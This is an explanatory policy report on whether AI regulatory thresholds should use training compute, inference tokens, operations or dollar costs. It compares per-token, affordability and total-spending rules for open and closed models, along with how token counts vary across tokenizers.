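# Choosing Cost or Compute Metrics for AI Regulatory Thresholds That Cover Open and Closed Models

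## How AI thresholds work and how running a model is metered

An AI threshold is a number set in a law or policy. A developer whose model exceeds it takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, reporting to a regulator or protecting the model's files from theft. Most thresholds so far measure the computation used to produce the model, as the European Union's AI Act does at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the AI Act with a since-revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging approach, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to the computation used to run a model.

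That gap matters more than it used to, because many models now do better on hard problems when they work on them for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warned that heavy spending on running a model could raise it from below a training threshold to the level of models above it. Legislators might therefore consider a threshold based on the cost of running a model. Whether they could set one, and whether it could cover both models that anyone can download and models that developers sell only as an online service, depends on what happens when a model runs and who can measure it.

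### Why the line is a number

A law that covered "dangerous models" would be hard to apply, because nobody knows which models those are until someone has tested them, and the tests are costly and open to dispute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out what the quantity used for an initial threshold needs instead. The developer must be able to measure it cheaply. It should be known early, so that duties such as securing the model can apply from the start. Computation meets this requirement because companies plan large training runs in detail and can estimate the computation before they begin. Outsiders should also be able to check the quantity, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. Finally, the quantity should be hard to lower without making the model weaker.

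The threshold must also exclude the many systems that pose no large-scale danger. Heim and Koessler estimated the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $70 million for 10<sup>26</sup>, which keeps most start-ups and university groups out of scope. At the end of 2024, only around 20 models appeared to be above the European threshold, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

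A compute threshold measures risk only indirectly. More training computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to raise the possible harm, but each of these relationships is imprecise. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to serve as an initial filter. Models that exceed it would be examined more closely, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and advises against basing high-stakes decisions on a compute figure. Other fields use thresholds in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

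A threshold based on running costs would likewise need to be countable, checkable and lenient towards small developers, though it would not need to measure danger precisely. It has a disadvantage on timing, because a developer can forecast what a model will cost to run but can measure it only once the model exists.

### Training and inference

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a particular arrangement. Training adjusts those numbers by exposing the model to data. This work is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures a total, and people often confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week at full speed. Reaching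 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the same week would take about 53,000 such chips.

Inference is the running of a trained model to answer requests. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a cost that recurs with every use. This difference is awkward for regulators because training compute, the computation that goes into producing a model, has a definite total, while inference compute has no natural one. Inference compute could mean the operations behind one answer, one finished task, one customer's month of use or the whole world's use of the model, and these differ by many orders of magnitude. Here it means the operations for one request or one task unless a total is named.

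Ord also argues that existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included running costs would depend partly on how someone uses the object. He calls this "a different and more challenging kind of governance threshold". Regulators could avoid part of this difficulty by specifying one use in advance and measuring every model on it, but they would then have to justify their choice of use.

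### One request, from prompt to answer

When someone types a question, software splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are often pieces of words. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) points out that each model family splits text in its own way, so the same sentence gives different token counts in different families.

The model then works in two phases, described in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025). During prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. During decode, it generates the rest one at a time, using each new token to produce the next, until it generates a special token that marks the end. Prefill is limited by the speed of arithmetic, while decode is limited mostly by the speed of memory, because the chip has to fetch the model's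 weights again at every step. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, the server can keep its intermediate results for that text and skip the repeated work. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) explains this technique, which is called prefix caching.

Requests to language models used to consist mostly of input tokens. In the 2024 logs of Microsoft's Azure service that Agrawal and colleagues tabulate, the median conversation request had 928 input tokens and 41 output tokens, and the median coding request had 1,928 and 8. Reasoning models can reverse this proportion because they work through a problem in reasoning tokens, which the user may never see, before answering. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for developers, gives an example of a request with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024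 were reasoning tokens and about 160 were the answer. The amount of reasoning varies with the problem, from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and with an effort setting that the customer chooses, so the cost of running a model can vary even for the same question.

OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens and bills them as output, but withholds the raw text. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, describes much the same practice. Customers see at most a summary written by a different model, and the billed count does not match the text on the screen. Customers of closed models therefore largely have to trust the provider's count of output tokens, which includes reasoning.

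An agent repeats the whole cycle. It is a model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and continue on its own until the task is done. In a small example from Anthropic's guide, a model asked about the weather in Paris reasons, requests a weather tool, receives the reading and then writes its reply. This takes two calls to the model, and a coding agent may make dozens. The program typically resends the entire history with each call. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the model reads 1,275,000 tokens over 50 calls, although the final history contains only 50,000.

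Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by having eight models repair 500 real software faults. On average, an agentic task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching, so a threshold measured in output tokens would miss most of it.

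### Three meters on the same request

For the small request in OpenAI's guide, a regulator could read a count of 1,186 generated tokens from the token meter, or 1,261 tokens including the input.

Metering a model by operations requires some information about it. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a study of systems that screen conversations for harmful content, estimated the computation used by other developers' open-weight models. It took the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token, often a small part of the whole) from each developer's published description and allowed about two operations per active parameter per token. By this method, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 18 billion active parameters, would have performed about 45 trillion FLOP to process the 1,261 tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 8 billion active parameters for tokens it reads and 16 billion for tokens it writes,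 would have needed about 39 trillion. These figures only illustrate the method, since either model would have divided the prompt into tokens differently and produced a different amount of reasoning. At 45 trillion FLOP per request, it would take about 220 billion requests to use as much computation as a training run at the European threshold.

The money meter starts from the list price, the price a provider publishes. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the sample request costs 1.2 cents, about 85% of it for reasoning. The same token counts would cost 6 cents on the larger GPT-6 Astra and 0.06 cents on the small GPT-6 Luna, so the price of the same number of tokens can differ a hundredfold between models. A web search adds one cent plus the cost of the tokens it brings in, which would nearly double the bill on Sol.

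The meters cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A server usually handles many requests together and fetches the weights once per step for the whole group, so each request's share of the hardware depends on how busy the server is. Aun and colleagues proved that, under this kind of sharing, no per-request meter can simultaneously add up across requests, be independent of other traffic and exactly match the resources used. Serving cost, which is what the provider spends on hardware, energy and operation, therefore depends partly on the provider's traffic. The provider sets its price separately, with whatever margin or discount it chooses.

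### Who holds the weights and who sees the meter

With a closed model, the developer or its partners keep the weights and run the model on their own machines as a service for others. They can measure the operations, tokens and money that each use takes, while their customers see only token counts and a bill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the public page for that model, gives the longest input and output it accepts and the price per token, but customers can't work out the number of operations from these figures. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, note that a company buying queries from an outside provider may not learn how much computation they took, while the costs are "unambiguous and auditable".

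An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and, with the right hardware, run. People who run it on their own machines can count every token, including reasoning tokens, and closely estimate the number of operations. They pay for chips and electricity rather than by the token. The developer doesn't see this use, and neither does a regulator unless the user reports it. Many customers instead rent the model from a hosting company, which then counts the tokens, and its counts may be wrong. In a forum post, *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*, a customer of the host Groq described an OpenAI open-weight model whose reasoning was visible in the response while the field for reasoning tokens read zero. The total output count still worked. This is one user's complaint, but it shows that even the split between reasoning and answer tokens depends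 on the host's software.

Ansari points out that the developer who trains a model, the company that runs it and the person who sends the requests are often three different parties. A developer's duty may therefore depend on a number that only another party can see. Ord observes that when an open-weight model needs a lot of inference to perform well, its users pay for ability that the developer would otherwise have paid for in training.

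Excluding open-weight models from a threshold would be hard to justify on grounds of risk, though it would make the rule simpler. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the most capable open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Users can also remove open-weight models' safeguards. A rule that covers both kinds of model has to work with the following measurements.

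| Meter | Unit | Who can read it for an open-weight model | Who can read it for a closed model | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens generated | Output tokens | Whoever runs the model; others with the hardware can run it and count | The provider; customers see the count but usually not the raw reasoning | The input, including an agent's resent history; the size of the model |
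| Operations performed | FLOP | Anyone who has the token counts and the number of active parameters, approximately | The provider | Time spent waiting on memory; work done by outside tools; any tokens nobody recorded |
| Money paid | Dollars | A host's customers, from the bill; people running it themselves, from their hardware and power costs | The provider and its customers, from the list price and the bill | The computation behind the price; the provider's margin |

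## Decide what an inference-cost threshold should pick out

A regulator that can count tokens, operations or dollars still has to decide which models the threshold should cover. A high running cost may indicate a very large model or very heavy use, while a low one may mean that many people can afford to do something dangerous with the model. Legislatures have not yet had to choose among these concerns because the thresholds they have enacted are based on training.

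### What the laws count now

Article 51 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Under Recital 111, this cumulative count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, so inference that a developer runs to produce training material already counts, but inference after release does not. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission and may argue that the model is an exception.

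The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, along with the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
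- the number of business users and registered end users

Running cost is not among the listed criteria, but the Commission can amend the criteria and the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The EU could therefore add an inference measure without reopening the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at tasks and so teach it to reason. The law then looks at the company. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year owes extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, also combine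 training compute with a revenue test, and New York's revenue line is likewise $500 million. (SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have added a test of training cost at market prices.)

The revenue test spares small companies, but regulators can learn little about a model from its developer's revenue. A developer that gives its weights away may earn almost nothing from a model that thousands of other firms run.

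Ansari's comparison, which found that no regime attached a duty to inference, left out these state laws, but they don't change the result. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act, comes closest to an exception. It requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess a model, as Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of the essay discussed above. But that duty applies only to models that the Act already treats as posing systemic risk, so inference affects how a developer tests a model, not whether the model is covered.

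### How inference weakens a training threshold

Ord's warning about models that start below a training threshold comes with a rule of thumb for estimating how far inference can lift them:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, might be given 10,000 times the usual inference compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude. Since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, it should then perform roughly like a model trained with 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10<sup>27</sup>. It would match systems above the European and Californian thresholds, even though its own training compute is below both.

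The 0.7 figure is uncertain. Ord cites earlier work suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. Across that range, the same model would perform like one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, and at the low end it would only just reach California's threshold.

The formula also has no ceiling, but Ord acknowledges that many ways of spending more on inference reach a plateau, beyond which extra compute adds nothing. He also acknowledges that a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it. Developers have been raising the point at which this happens. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model at the time. Users can also multiply inference spending on only the few tasks they care about. Training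 doesn't allow this, because a larger model costs more on every request.

### The proposal to lower the line to 10<sup>25</sup>

More efficient training can also keep capable models below the same thresholds. Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in a LessWrong post (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows the largest models to exceed that figure, and guessed that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable did.

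According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs on its own can miss capable models, and that an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face had fallen outside regulation for this reason. Anthropic had called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for models from large developers.

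It is fair to ask a company that proposes the lower threshold who would bear the burden. McCandlish answered that Anthropic probably trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the change would newly cover more of its models than of most other developers'. Outsiders have trouble checking this because the laboratories keep their training compute secret, and outside estimates of Anthropic's had generally been too high. That is a problem for a measure that appeals partly because it is easy to verify. A regulator could settle the question with access to cloud records, which the public doesn't have.

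A lower threshold could also cover well-funded start-ups, which can afford the $7 million or so that a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs. Restricting the rule to large developers would protect these start-ups but leave their models uncovered, however capable they are. The benefit of a lower threshold may not last, either. By Ord's formula, a model trained with just under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needs only about 27 times its usual inference to match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>, and the amount of inference that reasoning models use already varies by more than that from one question to the next.

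Some plans for international agreements assume that inspectors can watch every computing cluster large enough to produce a dangerous model. This becomes harder as the necessary cluster shrinks. A threshold on running cost wouldn't solve the problem, since inference needs even less concentrated hardware than training does.

### Why training thresholds may still be worth keeping

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is the most detailed defence of training thresholds against Ord's argument. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has a large stake in the question because its governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is where Ord's example begins.

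Ruiloba Portilla grouped benchmark results by training compute and inference tokens, then compared the best scores in each group. In every half-year of releases, scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with around 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needed 111,300.

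The paper says that each order of magnitude of training saved requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, which is the reciprocal of Ord's 0.7. Its own token counts imply that the smaller model needs slightly less extra inference, a factor of 14 or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The increase is smaller still if measured in computation rather than tokens. Under the usual recipe for training, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters and so does about a third of the work per token. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only four or five times the operations.

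So the defence rests on the plateau more than on the exchange rate, on which Ruiloba Portilla and Ord roughly agree. If extra inference stops helping after a few orders of magnitude, training compute sets an upper limit on what a model can do, and a training threshold still picks out the models with the highest limits. The evidence for this plateau is decent but not decisive. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so some of the levelling off comes from the tests themselves. The best scores at different token counts also come from different models, built by teams of different skill.

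A cleaner comparison in the same paper uses two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token, but on tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more. A single coefficient such as 0.7 therefore averages over tasks that behave quite differently, and a dangerous task could be far from that average in either direction.

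The number of tokens at which scores peaked also grew over time on most of the benchmarks in the study. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain viable but should allow for the jump that inference can add. Ord reaches a similar conclusion in the revised version, which is milder than the original, and argues that the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. Ansari regards training thresholds as a useful first screen that needs to be combined with other measures.

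This evidence gives little reason to replace training thresholds. There is a better case for supplementing them, because they can miss a model trained with modest compute that becomes dangerous when someone uses a lot of compute to run it, and inference is getting cheaper. The right supplement depends on what a drafter means by inference cost.

### Three rules that go by the same name

A *per-token rule* would cover models that are expensive to run per token, on the assumption that expensive models are large. An *affordability rule* would cover models that can complete a specified dangerous task for less than a specified sum, on the assumption that a cheap ability will spread. A *total-spending rule* would cover models, or companies, whose inference costs total a very large sum in a year.

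The three rules can pick out three different models. Suppose the per-token rule covers models that cost more than $20 per million output tokens, the affordability rule covers those that cost less than $15 per solved task, and the total-spending rule covers those with spending above $1 billion a year. These figures are made up and count only output tokens. Cost per solved task is the average spending per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed.

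| | Large model | Small, persistent model | Popular model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List price per million output tokens | $50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Output tokens per attempt at the dangerous task | 200,000 | 4 million | 4 million |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 50% | 20% | None |
| Cost per solved task | $20 | $10 | Cannot do it |
| Worldwide spending on inference per year | $50 million | $5 million | $2 billion |
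| Rule that covers it | Per-token | Affordability | Total-spending |

The large model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds at the dangerous task half the time. The small one costs $2 and succeeds one time in five, so each success costs $10 on average, compared with $20 for the large model. Yet a per-token rule would not cover the small model, and a statute that referred only to "high inference cost" would cover the large model and exempt the one that more people could afford to misuse. The statute has to specify whether duties apply above or below the threshold, because an affordability rule applies them to models whose cost falls below it.

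The per-token rule is the easiest to apply but duplicates training compute, and does so badly. The appendix to Ord's revised version approximates a model's lifetime computation, leaving out constant factors, as

C ≈ ND + C<sub>post-training</sub> + dNI

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of times people use the model and I the number of tokens per use. N appears in both the training term and the deployment term, which is why a high cost per token hints at a large training run. But under the usual recipe developers increase N and D together, so a hundredfold increase in training compute raises the work per token only tenfold.

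Even that link is weakening. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking by a factor of about 0.58 a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. The per-token rule also doesn't address the problem that prompted the search for an inference threshold, because when a model reasons for 10,000 times as long, I rises but the cost of each token stays roughly the same.

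A total-spending rule measures reach, much as the AI Act's count of business users does. It suits concerns about how many people depend on a system, or about a developer running a great many copies of a model internally, but it is poor at detecting a dangerous individual use. With Ord's typical figures for a GPT-4-level model (10<sup>12</sup> parameters, 10<sup>13</sup> training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer), deployment uses more compute than training after about ten billion answers. A single task given 100,000 times the usual inference would generate 100 million tokens. That is 0.001% of the tokens in ten billion answers, too small a share to notice in an annual total.

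The affordability rule addresses Ord's problem because it is based on what a model can do when someone pays for more inference. It is also the hardest rule to draft, since the drafter has to specify a task, a sum of money and an acceptable success rate.

The right dollar threshold depends on the harm. Ord observes that if performance depends on a hundred times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, so a high cost limits harms that require many copies, such as mass fraud. A high cost gives much less protection when one success is enough to cause the harm. A person seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon has only a few questions and might pay thousands of dollars for the answers. A $15 threshold would be far too low, and a regulator might want $10,000 or more.

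An affordability rule would also cover more models every year without anyone changing the text. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a general set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year, or 27 on a weighted estimate that excludes an outlying series. If a dangerous task followed the slower rate, one that cost $1,000 today would cost about $37 in a year. This is correct for a rule about access, though it means that a developer can acquire duties for a model it released long ago.

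No single number serves all these purposes. Drafters who want to identify the biggest developers can already use training compute and revenue, so a price per token adds little. If the concern is cheap misuse, they need the affordability rule, despite its difficulty. Total spending belongs with measures of reach.

### A threshold on the model or on its use

Ord objects that any inference threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. This objection is strongest against a threshold on total spending. Two companies could run identical weights and only one would cross the threshold. The developer might not know this had happened and might be unable to prevent it.

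DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero shows how much of a model's ability can lie outside its weights. It combined a trained network with a search through possible moves, which is a form of inference. In Ord's account, it was rated 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. AlphaGo Lee, the earlier version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, was rated 3,739, so AlphaGo Zero's network was well above or well below that level depending on how much computation its operators gave it. Regulators using a threshold based only on the network would have had to choose one of its two ratings.

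That example weakens the objection as much as it supports it. If ability depends partly on use, a threshold that ignores use measures the wrong thing, however clear it is. An affordability rule partly solves this problem by fixing the use in advance. The result then describes the model under stated conditions, just as a car's fuel consumption figure describes the car on a standard test cycle. A better agent program or a price cut can still change the result while the weights stay the same.

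Ord suggests an alternative based only on training. A law could cover all models pre-trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, along with models above a lower figure, such as 10<sup>24</sup>, if their developers trained them further to make use of long inference. This tests the model itself and needs no price or reference task. Ord concedes that it is more complicated and less clear-cut than a single threshold. Developers also now routinely train general-purpose models to reason, so the second part would apply to most new models and the effective threshold would drop to 10<sup>24</sup>. A run of that size costs around $700,000, based on scaling down Heim and Koessler's estimate, so the law would cover university groups and small firms unless a revenue test exempted them.

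Another option is to treat inference as a matter of use and monitor it where it runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, proposed that cloud providers track and report large spending on inference. This rule would apply to a customer's total spending, so it would naturally lead to closer scrutiny of the customer rather than duties for the developer. It would treat open-weight and closed models alike as long as both ran on rented machines.

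Ansari explains why monitoring inference would be harder than monitoring training. A training customer is usually identifiable and commits to a long job, whereas inference consists of a great many small requests, many of them from software. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording that a training run took place. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found that the technology needed for fifteen is already in commercial use, but this assumes that the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't very sophisticated. None of the twenty was adequate against a state. Cloud providers' reports would not cover people who run a model on their own hardware, and inference doesn't need a single giant data centre that an inspector could find.

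Reporting by cloud providers might help a regulator learn who is spending heavily. But it would be an unreliable trigger for a developer's duties, and it would miss the few expensive requests that matter most for some kinds of misuse.

### Pretraining loss and capability scores as alternatives

Some developers would rather measure a model's ability more directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Under this proposal, companies would agree on limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

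One clear advantage of loss over FLOP is that it reflects better algorithms. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these figures to calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A compute threshold would not have detected any part of the acceleration that came from better methods.

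Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is valuable as a research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the figure by changing how they train the model or format the test, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

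Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show how much a measure based on loss can miss. GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a much better loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o1 as equals and GPT-4.5 as the most advanced of the three. o1 differs from GPT-4o mostly because it was trained to reason at length, so loss doesn't capture the change that makes inference budgets matter.

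Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same gap over time. Ivanov fitted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The ratio is 52%, with a range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov also notes that perplexity can be misleading, since a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

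Ivanov, an outsider, could compute the base model's perplexity on any text because the model was available to download. For a closed model, normally only the developer can do this. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code as the test text, so the levels of their published figures can't be compared. To cover both open and closed models with one rule, a regulator would have to supply a common text and keep it secret from developers, who could otherwise train on it.

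Capability indices reflect the effects of reinforcement learning because they score the finished model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate benchmark difficulty and model ability together, which allows comparisons between models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as in the two years before.

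A legal threshold would have to allow for the scores' margin of error. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, so a threshold of 155 would leave that model's status open to argument. Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation, Anthropic's index started from Epoch's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Outsiders could not reproduce a threshold based on such an index. A general score may also be a poor measure of a particular danger, since a model can improve at mathematics without becoming better at designing a pathogen.

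A capability index also depends on inference, because each benchmark result depends on how long the evaluators let the model reason and how many attempts they allowed. A capability threshold therefore includes an inference budget even if the law doesn't state one. Ord suggests making this budget explicit by testing models on specific tasks with substantial budgets, and notes that the EU could do this under the AI Act, but California could not under SB 53 as it stands. If the budget is set in dollars, the test becomes an affordability rule.

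## Count output tokens

To apply an affordability rule, a regulator needs a record of what a model used to complete a task. Output tokens, including hidden reasoning, are the easiest thing to record because counting them doesn't require knowing the hardware or the number of parameters. Providers already count them for billing. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. Customers can also cap the output tokens per request, so a regulator could set a budget in the same unit.

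Governments have begun to collect token counts too. China's National Data Administration reported that the country was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024, according to Aun and colleagues. A rough total is enough for national statistics, but a threshold needs a definition of which tokens to count.

### What to include in the count

Suppose a rule depends on whether a model can complete a task within 50,000 output tokens. A tester's program works on the task as follows (the figures are invented):

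| What the program ran | Output tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Chosen attempt, visible answer | 500 |
| Chosen attempt, hidden reasoning | 20,000 |
| Two parallel attempts that the program discarded | 41,000 |
| An attempt that broke off and had to start again | 8,000 |
| A smaller helper model that searched documents | 5,000 |
| A summary of the earlier history | 2,000 |
| Total | 76,500 |

The task took 500 tokens under a rule that counts only the visible answer, 20,500 under one that also counts the reasoning behind that answer, and 76,500 under one that counts everything. The model is within the budget under the first two rules and over it under the third.

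A count of visible text would be nearly useless for reasoning models. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) told eight models to answer in clipped language. This made GPT-4o and two Claude models cheaper on all five benchmarks, but it made GPT-5.4 cheaper on only two, because hidden reasoning accounted for most of that model's bill. The wording of the prompt also affects the count. When the researchers removed small grammatical words from the questions, GPT-5.4's input fell by about 15 tokens per question and its output rose by 18. Testers therefore have to give every model exactly the same prompt.

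The count should include discarded attempts because the program needed several answers to choose from. According to OpenAI's guide, the company's "pro" mode already adds up all the model work behind a final answer and bills for the total. A customer who instead sends three ordinary requests and keeps the best answer gets three separate records, and a rule that counted only the chosen answer would make the same method appear to use far fewer tokens. Attempts that reach the token limit should count too. According to the guide, a model can use its whole token allowance on reasoning and return no visible answer, and the customer still pays. A drafter could reasonably exclude attempts lost to network faults, since those faults have nothing to do with the model.

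Testers should list a helper model's tokens under that model's name, since a token from a small model takes less compute to generate than one from a large model. They can leave out tokens from the model that Anthropic uses to summarise Claude's reasoning for display. Those tokens don't help solve the task because, according to Anthropic's guide, Claude never receives the summary.

During long tasks, OpenAI's service can compress the conversation into an encrypted item that keeps the important content in fewer tokens. When a program requests this compression separately, the call has its own usage record, so a tally of ordinary responses would miss it. GPT-5.6 and its sister models also reread their reasoning from earlier turns by default. A consistent rule would count compressed text and reasoning as output once, when the model writes them, and as input each time the model rereads them.

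Input needs its own columns, one for fresh text and one for text that the server has cached, because input made up most of the cost of the coding agents that Bai and colleagues measured. Cached input should be counted even though providers charge little for it, because the model still has to read it for each new token it generates. On Claude Fable 5.2, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the price of fresh input. But when Aun and colleagues measured a small Llama model generating 420 tokens, a cached input token used about 58% as much of the hardware's resources as a fresh one.

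### Different tokenizers, different counts

Even complete accounting rules don't make counts comparable across model families, because each family has its own tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compares ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. Characters per token differed by 20% to 50% between the highest and lowest tokenizers on most kinds of text, including essays, technical papers and Python code, and by 100% on strings of digits and on emojis.

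The newest Claude tokenizer widens the gap. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted the tokens in 123 English news documents using seven current tokenizers. Six each produced between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens, while Claude's produced 84,000, nearly 60% more.

The differences are much larger in some other languages. Aun and colleagues found that the number of tokens for the same Tamil text varied more than fivefold across 16 tokenizers, compared with 1.22-fold for English. Tokenizers from a single company can also differ widely. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that Hindi text took 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's.

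A developer can therefore move a model across a threshold by changing the tokenizer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it told customers that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content. Anthropic later put the increase at roughly 30% in its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, which uses the same tokenizer. With a 30% increase, a model that used to write 80,000 tokens on a reference task would write 104,000, crossing a threshold of 100,000 even if its text stayed the same.

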